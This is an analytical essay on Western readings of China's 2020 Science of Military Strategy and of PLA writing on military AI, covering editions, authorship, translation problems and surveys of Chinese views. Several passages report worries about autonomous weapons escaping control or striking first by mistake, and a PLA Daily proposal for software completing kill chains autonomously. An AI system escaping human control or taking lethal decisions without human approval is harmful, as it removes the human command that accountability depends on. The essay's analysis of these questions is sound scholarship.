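# How Western analysts read China's Science of Military Strategy and Chinese military writing on AI in war

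## What is the Science of Military Strategy, and where does it stand among Chinese military texts?

The *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学, *Zhanlüexue*) is a Chinese textbook on how to plan and conduct war at the strategic level. Its readers are senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Foreign specialists study the book because better evidence is scarce. The Commission does not publish China's military strategy in full, and the PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. The latest known edition came out in August 2020 and gives more space to artificial intelligence (AI) than earlier editions did. How much an outsider can infer from the book about Chinese leaders' decisions or the PLA's abilities depends first on who wrote it and for whom.

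### The editions and their makers

Two Chinese military institutions have written books under this title. The National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing trains commanders from senior colonel upward, and the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) is a research institute. *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, a 2021 China Brief article by Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University, lists the editions. The AMS published its own in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The NDU published one in 1999 and another in 2015, and revised the latter in May 2017 and August 2020. The NDU's 2017 revision is therefore the earlier text to compare with the 2020 edition, not the AMS's 2013 book.

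The title pages of the Academy of Military Science's (AMS) *战略学* (2013) name the academy's strategy research department as compiler and place the book in a series of academic works, next to volumes on Indian military thought and defense economics. The NDU's version is course material, and earlier editions have been on the university's curriculum. It is uncertain whether the AMS will produce another edition. Wuthnow mentions that PLA contacts have suggested the NDU may now handle strategy while the AMS concentrates on lower levels of war. No newer NDU edition had come to light by December 2026, but one may exist, as six years is a long gap for a book that the university had revised twice in the previous five.

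Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang was editor-in-chief of the 2020 edition and, at the time, the NDU's deputy commandant. By July 2023 he was its president, according to UPNM's *CV of Xiao Tianliang*, a short biography on the website of Malaysia's defense university. It is unclear whether he still holds the post. He has spent much of his career teaching and researching strategy, and also served as acting deputy chief of staff of the navy's South China Sea fleet. Two of his other books deal with war control and the use of armed forces outside war, each of which has a chapter in the textbook. The CV also lists study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, in August 2014 and July 2021, presumably because he lectured at them. If so, he probably has a fair idea of what its members want officers to learn, but that does not mean he speaks for them.

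Xiao led a "drafting team" that included Major General Lou Yaoliang, deputy director of the NDU's National Security College, and two professors from its Military Strategy Research Office, Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao. One to three specialists wrote each chapter, and the team coordinated the results, so that in Wuthnow's judgment the book "reads like a coherent whole." A team under Xiao had done the same for the 2015 and 2017 versions. Because Xiao led all three, a change of editor can't explain differences between the 2017 and 2020 texts, though a change of chapter author might.

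The 2020 edition has 452 pages and 25 chapters, none of them devoted to AI. The first six chapters cover general theory, such as strategic judgment, decision and planning, mostly in abstract terms that could apply to any army. The next nine cover crises, deterrence, the planning and control of war, and operations abroad. The last ten deal with building up the forces, from the army, navy, air force and rocket force to space, cyber, logistics, the armed police and the reserves. The 2017 revision was ten pages shorter and lacked only the chapter on the joint logistics force, which the PLA set up in September 2016, too late for that revision to cover.

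### Where a textbook ranks

Chinese military thought has an official order of precedence, and in 2020 four researchers at RAND, a US research organization, set it out. Burke, Gunness and colleagues, in *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, drew on Chinese reference works and earlier Western scholarship to describe three levels:

- At the top is the Party's military guiding theory, a body of thought that runs from Marx through Mao Zedong to Xi Jinping. Each new leader adds to it, and each addition requires changes further down.
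- Next come the strategic principles and the military strategy itself. The Central Military Commission issues these as "military strategic guidelines" (军事战略方针), which set out the threats China faces, the kind of war the PLA must prepare for and how it should build its forces.
- Operational concepts and doctrine connect those principles to the ways and means of fighting. RAND assigns this level to the Commission and the AMS.

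The guidelines matter most in this scheme. They have always included "active defense", which for Mao meant wearing down an invader by trading space for time. The term has since come to cover operations farther from China's borders that are defensive in strategic purpose but often offensive in execution. The type of war described in the guidelines has changed more often. Burke and colleagues list guidelines from 1956 onward, including "Lure the Enemy in Deep" (1964), "Local Wars Under Modern, High-Tech Conditions" (1993) and "Informatized Local Wars" (2015).

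The 1993 change shows how a high-level strategic decision becomes doctrine. Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, and his strategists had watched American forces use networked precision weapons in the first Gulf War and concluded that China could not cope with such an opponent in a conflict over Taiwan. The new guidelines redirected research and weapons buying. PLA-wide conferences in 1996 and 1997 agreed on basic guidance for joint operations, in which the services fight as one force. In 1999, six years after the strategic decision, the Commission issued new operations regulations that a committee had spent four years drafting. The RAND researchers regard these regulations as the first real Chinese joint doctrine.

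RAND's list stops in 2015, but the Commission has since adopted another version of the guidelines. Xi's report to the Party congress in October 2017 still referred to the guidelines "for new conditions". The government's defense white paper of July 2019, *China's National Defense in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2019), instead has a guideline "for a new era". *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation*, an article in The Strategist on Xi's 2022 speech, dates the new-era strategy from January 2019. In the postscript to the 2020 edition, Xiao's team named the setting of these guidelines as a development behind their revision of the textbook. It is fairly clear, then, that the leadership set the guidelines before the government published a summary, and that the NDU rewrote its textbook afterward.

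That summary commits China to active defense, to striking only after an attack and to "both containing and winning wars", but it omits most of what a foreign planner would like to know. The textbook can help fill that gap. The guidelines rest partly on a judgment about the "basic operational form", the dominant way of fighting to which the PLA must adapt. Wuthnow noticed that the 2020 edition changes this from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated joint operations", a more advanced stage in which forces coordinate across land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum and the "cognitive domain" of human perception. He thinks the drafters had probably seen the guidelines or other non-public documents. If so, the new phrase may reflect the Commission's own wording. It may also be the NDU's elaboration, and readers can't tell which from the text.

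Textbooks don't fit into any of RAND's three levels. Burke and colleagues use them as evidence about the levels, for example by taking a definition of integrated joint operations from the 2013 AMS edition. In his China Brief article, Wuthnow calls the books "doctrinal teaching materials", which explain to officers the thinking behind doctrine but are not doctrine themselves. Binding doctrine appears in documents like the 1999 regulations, or the outline for joint operations that the Commission issued in November 2020, three months after the textbook came out. The textbook also covers only strategy, the highest level of war. The NDU's companion volume on campaigns, the level between strategy and tactics, was last updated in 2006, and Wuthnow wondered in 2021 how the PLA would fill the gap.

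Other American institutions rank the 2020 edition higher, or at least describe it more loosely. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force's center for research on Chinese aerospace, made an English version with automated translation software. It introduces the book in its *In Their Own Words* series as "a capstone document on PRC's current military strategy". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, hosts a translation of the PLA National Defense University (NDU)'s *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020) and calls the book an "authoritative study reference" for senior officers. Specialists call a source authoritative when it states an institution's position and not only its author's. The CSIS wording fits if the institution is the NDU and the position is what the NDU teaches. "Capstone document" suggests something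 closer to the guidelines, but how the book was made does not support that.

### The three stages, and what Xi has said about AI

Chinese military writers divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization means equipping the force with modern weapons and vehicles. Informatization (信息化) means linking them through information networks. Intelligentization (智能化, *zhinenghua*) means building AI and related technologies into the force; Wuthnow's broad definition also includes robotics, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and big data analysis. "Intelligentized warfare" is the PLA's name for future warfare in which AI and autonomous systems are central. The PLA started each new stage before finishing the previous one.

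Xi put the third stage into a Party congress report in October 2017, though some analysts have denied this. Colonel Koichiro Takagi of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force states in the American journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that the concept did not come up at that congress. His article, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), contrasts this with the 2022 congress, where Xi used the word three times. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hold that the 2017 report did include the concept.

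They are right. In the bilingual text on the CSIS website, Xi calls on the armed forces to 加快军事智能化发展, in the official English "speed up development of intelligent military". The Chinese phrase contains *zhinenghua* (智能化), the word that Takagi counts in 2022. China Daily carried the English phrase on the day of the speech.

Translation causes a good deal of confusion here because official translators avoid the word "intelligentization" and use no consistent substitute. In 2017 they translated even "informatization" as "IT application". But translation does not fully explain Takagi's mistake, because the official 2022 English also omits "intelligentization" and he still found the 2022 mentions. Correcting him raises the 2017 count from zero to one and leaves the 2022 count at three, which still supports his broader point that Xi gave the subject more weight in 2022.

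The 2017 phrase was one item in a long sentence on combat readiness. The government gave more context in its white paper of July 2019, where it wrote that war was moving toward its informatized form and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese text again has *zhinenghua*, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* points out. The government also wrote that the PLA had "yet to complete the task of mechanization", urgently needed to improve its informatization and lagged "far behind the world's leading militaries". It planned to broadly achieve mechanization by 2020, basically complete military modernization by 2035 and have "world-class forces" by mid-century, but it set no separate date for intelligentization. The government wrote the white paper to explain its policy to foreigners and had some interest in looking modest,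 so the admission of backwardness is weaker evidence than it would be in an internal document.

By the next congress, in October 2022, Xi was treating the three stages as a single program. In the official English text posted by the Beijing Municipal Government (2022), he promised integrated development through "mechanization, informatization, and the application of smart technologies", where the last phrase is another translation of intelligentization. He told the PLA to study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it. He also wanted faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", which is more specific than anything on AI in the 2017 report's military section. These lines appear among many others on loyalty, deterrence, training and logistics. They show that Xi wants the force to use AI and its officers to think about it,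 but he did not specify which systems he wanted, how many, or how much control humans should have over them.

Xi's most recent major statement came on July 30, 2026, at a Politburo study session on military modernization, where Sun Zheng of the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office gave the lecture. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further development of the PLA's network information system, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The Chinese version, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), has 逐步构建智能化军事体系, which again uses *zhinenghua* and also includes "gradually" (逐步). Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) led with the campaign against corruption and left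 out "gradually" when it mentioned the intelligent military system. Nearly nine years after he told a Party congress to speed up, Xi was still describing an intelligentized force as something the PLA had to build.

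## Does the 2020 edition show a change in Chinese military policy on AI?

Xi had called for faster intelligentization almost three years before the NDU published its August 2020 revision, and the government had put "intelligent warfare" into a white paper in 2019, so the policy could not have begun with the textbook. The textbook may still show how much of that policy had reached the classroom, and whether the drafters knew of decisions the leadership had not made public. To find out, analysts need to compare it with the 2017 revision, as Wuthnow did for China Brief in 2021. In *Unmasking the Devil in the Chinese Details*, a January 2022 study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee counted more than 1,200 edits between the two revisions.

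### What the drafters changed

In the postscript, Xiao's team lists AI first among its reasons for the revision. The team wanted to adapt to a "major trend in the form of warfare", the shift from informatization to intelligentization. It also wanted to explain military struggle in the new era, incorporate the latest reforms of the armed forces and encourage new strategic theory.

The drafters are more guarded in the body of the book. Chapter 10, on war planning, has a new section on "informationized local wars", in Wuthnow's translation. ("Informationized" is another spelling of "informatized", and a local war is one with limited aims in a limited area.) On page 185 the drafters note a "rapid development of military intelligentization" and write that the "intelligentized features" of these wars "are becoming steadily more apparent". They still describe an informatized war, the type the PLA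 was to prepare for under the previous guidelines, and treat AI as a growing feature of it.

Another new section in Chapter 10 goes a little further. It covers wartime political work, through which the Party maintains control over the troops' thinking and organization. The drafters suggest that enemy psychological warfare and "inciting defections" have become more intense in "informationized and intelligentized" wars. This wording puts AI alongside informatization rather than treating it as a part of informatization. Clay and Lee also found that the 2020 edition no longer treats informatization as the sole condition of war. PLA writers had used "under informatized conditions" as a stock phrase for years, so this is a real change in vocabulary. Students at the NDU would be expected to learn the new wording, but it includes no instruction on what officers should do differently.

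The chapters on the services are more practical, and most of them now include intelligentization among the requirements for new capabilities. The 2017 section on naval equipment was about mechanized and informatized systems. In the rewritten 2020 version, the authors also call for progress in research and development on "intelligentized equipment" (p. 367). The new chapter on joint logistics covers "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities". The authors present all this as something the forces need, which suggests that the forces had too little of it, or none, in 2020. Wuthnow reports no quantities, deadlines or named weapons from any of these passages.

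Chapter 16, which opens the part of the book on building up the forces, comes closest to stating policy. According to Clay and Lee, the drafters call for fusing mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Xi promised much the same thing to the Party congress in October 2022, two years later. If the drafters took the idea from the unpublished guidelines, the textbook gave outsiders an early look at policy. But they may equally have taken it from other officers' articles.

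Wuthnow concludes that the 2020 edition is "not a fundamental rethinking of China's military strategy". The 1,200 edits average between two and three a page, but a changed word counts the same as a new section in that total. AI was only one of the subjects that the drafters revisited. They added sections on strategic reconnaissance and on joint operations at sea far from home. In the part on building up the forces, they most heavily rewrote the chapter on the People's Armed Police, which had been reorganized too late for the 2017 revision.

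Taylor Fravel (2016) reached a similar verdict in *China's Changing Approach to Military Strategy*, which compared the 2001 and 2013 editions of the AMS's book. He found that the 2013 edition kept traditional ideas such as active defense and adjusted them to new circumstances, and he called the result an evolution. The NDU's revisions were three years apart rather than twelve and had the same editor-in-chief, so a sharp break between them would be more surprising.

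### Mayer's "decisive doctrinal turn"

In *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), Peyton Mayer, a doctoral student who works on military innovation, calls the 2020 edition a "decisive doctrinal turn" that elevates intelligentized warfare to the "dominant paradigm of future conflict".

The postscript gives this reading some support. The drafters see a trend from informatization to intelligentization, so they presumably expect AI to dominate war at some point. But on page 185 they had not yet renamed the kind of war they were preparing officers for. Chapter 16's call to fuse the three stages also retains the two older ones, which makes sense for a force whose government had admitted a year earlier that it was still not fully mechanized. None of the book's 25 chapters is devoted to AI, which would be odd if the drafters already considered it the dominant paradigm.

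Showing a turn also requires comparing the 2020 edition with what came before. Mayer cites that edition in CASI's English version, without page numbers, and doesn't compare it with the 2017 text. Some of Mayer's claims about the book rest on other sources. For the claim that it presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, Mayer cites Fravel. Mayer also writes that the book "opens the door to speculation about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and that the Chinese frame AGI as an extension of intelligentization. The source for that framing is a Chinese article from 2024, which can't show what the NDU was teaching in 2020. Mayer's link between the book and DeepSeek can't show this either, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, didn't exist when the book came out.

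Mayer's argument about Party control has a firmer basis, since the drafters did add the section on political work. Mayer infers that Chinese military AI will have to meet tests of political reliability, perhaps through filters on its training data. That may well happen, but the new section, as Wuthnow describes it, is about people: troop unity, control of the news, and more active use of social media platforms such as WeChat and Weibo. He mentions nothing in it about training or restricting AI models.

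Mayer is more careful about results. He predicts that a shortage of advanced chips and a rigid command culture will hold the PLA back in the short term, and describes the textbook as a "doctrinal bet" on closing the gap later. This is a plausible description of Chinese ambitions, but the textbook is weak evidence for it.

### The machine translation

Anyone who reads the whole book in English is likely to use the version that the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) posted in January 2022. CASI relied on automated translation and tells readers to expect "inconsistencies and errors".

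One error is on the title page, which gives Xiao's role as "Zkey positionIAN". The Chinese for editor-in-chief is *zhubian*, and a person or a program had apparently replaced "hub" with "key position" throughout the document, even inside ZHUBIAN. This example won't mislead readers, but the same replacement would turn a network hub into a "network key position", which sounds like a piece of ground to defend, and readers couldn't tell from the page that the wording had been changed.

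Ordinary words cause more serious trouble for the question of AI policy. *Zhinenghua* can be translated as "intelligentized", "intelligent" or "smart", and the last two can also stand for other Chinese terms. A count of "intelligent" in the English file therefore reflects the translation software's output as well as the drafters' word choices. The software also may not distinguish reliably between "must", "should" and "can", which is often the only difference between an order, a recommendation and a remark. The English file is useful for finding a passage, but an analyst needs to check the Chinese page before basing an argument on the wording, and the matching page of the 2017 revision as well before claiming a change. Wuthnow worked this way, as did Clay and Lee, which is a good reason to trust their findings over Mayer's.

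### The missing warning about "technology traps"

Even a careful comparison of the editions shows only that the drafters changed the text. For instance, Clay and Lee noticed that the 2020 edition omits the 2017 revision's warning against foreign "technology traps". A technology trap is usually a promising but wasteful line of research that one country lures another into. Some people think the United States did this to the Soviet Union with its missile defense program in the 1980s. A military about to spend heavily on AI would obviously worry about such traps, so the deletion may look like a change of mind.

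The 2020 edition may have dropped the warning about foreign technological bait because its drafters had come to think that China could judge new technologies for itself, or that AI was plainly no trap. But a censor or a nervous editor may also have taken it out. Xi called for faster intelligentization in October 2017, five months after the earlier revision appeared, and from then on such a warning could have looked like doubt about his policy. Or the drafters may have needed the space. They added a chapter on logistics, two types of operation and at least two other sections, yet the book grew by only ten pages, when an average chapter takes about eighteen. Unless the publisher changed the layout, they must have cut a good deal elsewhere.

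Evidence from outside the book could separate these explanations:

- If the PLA as a whole had grown more confident, similar warnings should have faded from its newspapers and journals after 2017, along with admissions that China lags behind. The 2019 white paper counts slightly against this, because the government still described the PLA as far behind the leading militaries.
- If censors objected to the warning, it should have disappeared from public texts but survived in restricted ones, which foreigners rarely see.
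- If the cut was routine, PLA authors should have gone on printing such warnings openly, and the surrounding pages should show other cuts that have nothing to do with technology. A new chapter author would also make this explanation more likely.

The explanations can overlap, since a drafter who needs to cut a paragraph may well choose the one that could cause trouble. Without evidence that the cut reflected a decision about AI, routine editing is the safest guess, because any one of the more than 1,200 edits is more likely to be routine.

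### Can a textbook state policy?

Even if the drafters chose every word about AI with care, it would still be unclear whose view the words express. Western specialists have long called these books authoritative. China Brief's *The Latest Indication of the PLA’s Network Warfare Strategy* (2015) describes both the 2013 AMS edition and the 2015 NDU edition that way. Wuthnow also calls such teaching materials authoritative, but he concludes only that changes between editions show what the heads of China's military education system think officers need to know.

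One reason to read more into the 2020 edition is that Wuthnow thinks its drafters had probably seen the guidelines or other non-public documents. If so, what they wrote about AI was probably at least consistent with those documents. Chinese censors also approved the text. The argument is stronger for the AMS's book than for the NDU's, which seems to have gone through a lighter process. Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* describes the AMS's 2013 edition as the work of dozens of high-level authors over several years, and as a "heavily vetted consensus document".

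Vetting of this kind is good evidence of which views the book had to leave out. An officer who thought intelligentization was a mistake would not have been able to publish that view in 2020. Vetting is much weaker evidence that any particular sentence reflects official policy, because a censor who approves a sentence has only decided that it does no harm. Access to secrets has a similar drawback, because people who have read classified plans are not allowed to print them.

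The first argument against seeing a policy change in the 2020 edition concerns the book's influence on officers, which Clay and Lee consider almost impossible to assess. A senior colonel who took the course in 2020 could be a general by now, but nobody outside the PLA can tell whether he remembers page 185 or agreed with it when he read it.

The drafters may also have had foreign readers in mind. This suspicion goes back at least to the AMS's own English translation of its 2001 edition. In his review of that translation, *The Science of Military Strategy*, Andrew Erickson saw the book as a reflection of policy trends in Beijing, because its editors advised the Central Military Commission and the Politburo's Standing Committee. He also pointed out that the Chinese had deliberately made it accessible abroad, and that readers should consider what message it was meant to send. The argument is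 weaker for the 2020 edition, whose full English version came from an American institute, but Xiao's team must have known that Americans would get hold of the book. Even if they wrote with that in mind, it is hard to know how to correct for it, because they could have played up AI to deter an enemy or played it down to reassure one.

Some Chinese authors have denied the charge. Gregory Kulacki (2017), in *Chinese Military Strategy*, recounts a conversation with several people who wrote the 2013 AMS edition. Kulacki, who worked on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, had earlier used that edition to report that China could put its nuclear weapons on high alert and launch them on warning of an attack. He asked whether they should have been more explicit. They answered that they had not considered the effect on outsiders, because they were writing for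 the rest of the defense establishment and for China's political leaders, who would know what "can" meant. It meant that, in their view, launching on warning would not break China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, not that China had the technical ability to do it or planned to.

The AMS writers who spoke to Kulacki had worked on a different book and were talking to a foreigner, so their denial doesn't settle the matter for the NDU. Their explanation of the word "can" is more useful. They told him that the AMS does not assess China's technical capabilities or announce its leaders' intentions, and the NDU, as a university, has even less reason to do either. So when the NDU's writers say the navy needs intelligentized equipment, the natural reading is that they are giving their own opinion. Finding out whether anyone has ordered the equipment would require procurement records.

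It is unclear what would count as intelligentized equipment. In September 2021, a year after the textbook came out, Bassler and Noon (2021) wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had yet to adopt a definition of intelligentization, "let alone a formal plan" for it. They also described Chinese military theorists' writings about it as "not authoritative". They could not have ruled out a secret definition, since the guidelines are secret. But if officers had no agreed meaning, a requirement for intelligentized equipment would commit the navy to very little. A drone that picks its own targets would meet it, and so might a better maintenance database. This is another problem for Mayer, because an undefined term is hard to codify.

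On balance, the 2020 edition is good evidence that the NDU had begun to teach intelligentization as a normal part of strategy, but weak evidence of any decision that Xi and the government had not already announced. A future edition might deserve more weight as evidence of official policy. In January 2026, Chinese state media reported new regulations on the PLA's work on military theory. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, the regulations cover the content of this work and the procedures for publishing it, and emphasize understanding how to win informatized and intelligentized wars. If the PLA enforces them, the next strategy textbook will probably follow the official line more closely and show less of its authors' personal views.

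## What have analysts concluded from the wider Chinese military writing on AI?

The AI passages that Wuthnow, Clay and Lee found in the 2020 edition are about trends in warfare and the need for new equipment, and do not settle how much a commander should let a machine decide. Other Chinese authors have discussed that question at length in newspapers and journals. An earlier CSET study considered such writing worth reading because official plans are a poor guide to how AI develops in practice, and skeptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Articles can be cheap talk too, but there are thousands of them and their authors do not all agree. Western analysts who read them also disagree about whether the Chinese military is eager or wary about handing decisions to machines.

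### The "battlefield singularity"

The view that the PLA is eager to use AI in war goes back to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The title comes from PLA writers who expected AI to make combat too fast for the human mind, a point they called a singularity (奇点). Commanders would then no longer be able to stay "in the loop" and approve each decision. They would move "on the loop", supervising the machines but keeping ultimate authority. Kania also found open discussion of taking people "out of the loop", and concluded that the PLA might be less averse to this than the US military if it brought an advantage.

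Much of the excitement began in spring 2016, when the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. The PLA held high-level seminars on the match, and influential strategists took the result as proof that AI could help make decisions in war. One commentary likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. The comparison is shaky because both Go players can see every stone, unlike commanders in war. But it appealed to officers who wanted a way to overtake the United States. The PLA had failed to keep pace when American forces adopted information technology, and it feared another "generational gap". Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted" and spoke of 弯道超车, overtaking a rival on a bend.

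Kania saw "perhaps irrational enthusiasm" in this literature, but she did not present it as policy. She wrote that the PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy, that technical officers and commanders probably held different views, and that a consensus on removing humans was unlikely. Liu himself expected the highest form of intelligence to combine people and machines. Kania later wrote that PLA writers use "intelligentization" somewhat inconsistently, so two authors who favor it may want different things.

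Kania also expected the PLA's command habits to both encourage and hinder its use of AI. Senior commanders tend to hold on to authority, and some use modern communications to bypass intermediate officers and direct small units themselves. A general who distrusts his subordinates may welcome software that can replace their judgment. He may also be just as unwilling to delegate to software, especially in an army that answers to a political party. Kania mentions that the Chinese company Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party.

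Her evidence for eagerness is weaker than the title suggests. She thought China might face fewer legal and ethical constraints partly because PLA authors had written little about them, but it is hard to know what that silence means. Those authors also borrowed heavily from Americans. They studied the Pentagon's "Third Offset", a strategy that relied on AI and robotics to stay ahead of rivals, and Deep Green, an American research program of the 2000s meant to predict the course of a battle and suggest what a commander should do. Kania noted that they adopted American terms for teamwork between humans and machines without always defining them. Some writing that seems to show Chinese eagerness may therefore be a summary of American plans.

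Kania's most useful evidence about the textbook is in a footnote on her conversations with PLA academics, some of them from the NDU. She reported that instructors knew the concept of intelligentization and that some had begun to teach the effects of AI on future warfare. By 2020, the textbook may have been adding material that officers had already heard in lectures. In later work she drew on the NDU's 2017 revision and argued that it deserved more attention than the AMS's 2013 book.

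In *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) judged that weapons advertised as "autonomous" or "intelligentized" had so far built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was hard to evaluate.

### What "humans in command" allows

Later analysts read larger and better-defined sets of articles. In a 2021 study for CNA, an American research organization, Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed 52 articles on "intelligent warfare" that Chinese party, government and military media had published between October 2017 and December 2020. Most of the writers expected humans to remain in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level. A minority thought war would become so fast and complex that machines would eventually replace people completely.

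The majority based their view mainly on the role of people in war, not on faults in the technology. Many seemed to follow Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide the outcome of wars. They argued that humans must still design and manage the weapons, that war is about influencing a human enemy, and that machines lack creativity. An officer would find it awkward to contradict Mao on this in print, so fewer writers may hold this view in private.

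These writers also leave plenty of room for autonomy under human command. They expected people to exert only limited control over machines at the tactical level. In their sense, a general who decides when to attack but lets a drone swarm choose its targets is still in command. Whether these writers look wary or eager therefore depends on whether an analyst quotes them on strategy or on tactics.

Takagi found the same mixture in the PLA Daily, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. Of about 370 articles on military theory from 2023, 132 dealt with intelligentization, and 40 of these described uses for AI in military decision-making, compared with 27 for unmanned weapons. Some authors foresaw three phases. AI would first help a commander think through a mission, for instance by finding similar wars in history. It would then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions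 from planning to combat. One argument for taking the last phase seriously was that AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and might surpass most commanders too.

In other articles in the same newspaper, writers warned that unmanned weapons could escape control or strike first by mistake, and that a crisis could escalate unintentionally and faster than political leaders could respond. Takagi concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of the dangers and is betting on AI anyway. This conclusion answers the American experts who thought that Chinese theorists overlooked the weaknesses of AI. It is less convincing as a description of how the PLA as an institution reasoned, because the enthusiasts and the worriers may have been different people.

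### Do Chinese experts worry about escalation?

The best evidence of wariness comes from CSET. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI and concentrated on the 59 whose authors discussed obstacles. Many of the complaints are specific:

- **Data.** Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others worried that it has too little combat data to train on, and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting.
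- **Testing.** Some authors thought it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. Others complained that the PLA had no proper standards for the tests it could run.
- **Trust.** Several distrusted systems whose reasoning people cannot follow. One worry was what such systems might do in nuclear command or early warning.

Most of the scholars whom Bresnick cites also believed that emerging technologies could make preemptive strikes and arms races more likely and escalation harder to control. They still seemed to favor developing these technologies as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Some of their doubts are outdated, since scholars writing between 2020 and 2022 called AI "weak" and fit only for narrow tasks, which is no longer true of the best models. But better models do not by themselves give the PLA combat data.

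Bresnick inferred some of the Chinese authors' worries from their recommendations, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. If an author called for better sensors, Bresnick took this to mean that China's sensors were inadequate. This is a sensible way to read cautious people, but an author who makes sensors may just want the state to buy more of them.

In March 2026, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND found in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that PLA authors worried about many of the same practical problems, including scarce data and attacks on AI systems. The PLA authors also feared that officers did not understand AI, that it would make things up, and that it would trap commanders in "information cocoons" where they see only what the system selects. But the RAND researchers found little on escalation or on AI that escapes human control,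 and they described these omissions as potential blind spots.

The two surveys differ in almost every respect that could affect such a finding:

| | Bresnick | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2020–2022 | January 2024–July 2025 |
| Material | 130 journal articles, 59 of them on obstacles | More than 100 journal and press articles |
| Selection | Keyword search of a Chinese journal database | 16 mostly technical journals, plus keyword searches of news media |
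| Authors | PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59 | Mainly people at PLA units and institutes |
| Depth of reading | Full text | Full text, summary or abstract, depending on access |

Bresnick's search terms matter most, because six of his seven pairs combined AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and people who write about AI and strategic stability are likely to mention escalation. Wang and colleagues went through journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an engineer who has improved a drone's flight path has no reason to mention escalation. An engineer who has misgivings may also leave them out of the abstract.

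Civilians may be the main group that fears escalation. PLA affiliates wrote only a third of the 59 articles, and Bresnick does not say how many of those affiliates shared the fear. But in his survey, Takagi found warnings about unintended escalation in the PLA's own newspaper in 2023, which counts against this explanation.

Concern may also have faded after 2023, or editors may have begun to discourage it. But the RAND paper includes a counterexample from 2024, when three authors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action by a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States. Wang and colleagues say they cannot determine why PLA researchers write so little about these risks. They suggest that the researchers may lack interest, may have to confine the subject to restricted journals, or may think it belongs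 to civilian experts.

An analyst could settle much of this by repeating Bresnick's search on writing from 2024 and 2025. Until someone does, the difference in samples is a better explanation than a change in PLA thinking.

### Faster decisions, so far on paper

The RAND researchers found plenty of enthusiasm for speed. Much of what they read was about the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In a January 2025 PLA Daily article, two writers from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for the Taiwan area, described a scheme that resembles a ride-hailing app. Commanders would issue a live list of targets. Software would then compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain "autonomously".

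This is among the most enthusiastic writing in the literature, and it comes from a unit that might have to fight. Yet Wang and colleagues found "only conceptual discussions" in PLA publications of AI speeding up decisions in this way or coordinating several unmanned systems, with no concrete applications or publicized results. In logistics, by contrast, local units of the army, navy and air force had all reported using AI to manage their warehouses. The researchers also mention a state television program from January 2026, after their review period, about swarm tests in which one operator could control more than 200 drones. Those tests were trials of coordination, which doesn't require letting the swarm decide when to fire.

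The PLA may not have the missing applications, or it may keep them secret. Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much depth as logistics, so outsiders would see roughly the same gap in either case. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the PLA lacks such systems, but a better reason not to read the brigade's article as an account of how the PLA already operates.

Wang and colleagues also found no PLA journal articles or reports specifically about developing politically reliable AI, although civilian authorities were regulating AI-generated content at the time. They suggest that the PLA may assume that its systems will be loyal. If so, the tests of political reliability that Mayer predicts for Chinese military AI may already exist outside the PLA, or nobody may yet have thought them necessary.

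### Lim's count and the purges of 2026

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for what they say about command. The newspaper's writers repeatedly assure readers that machines may sort data and draft options, but a human commander makes the final decision, because only a person can bear the responsibility for war. The number of articles explicitly affirming this rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

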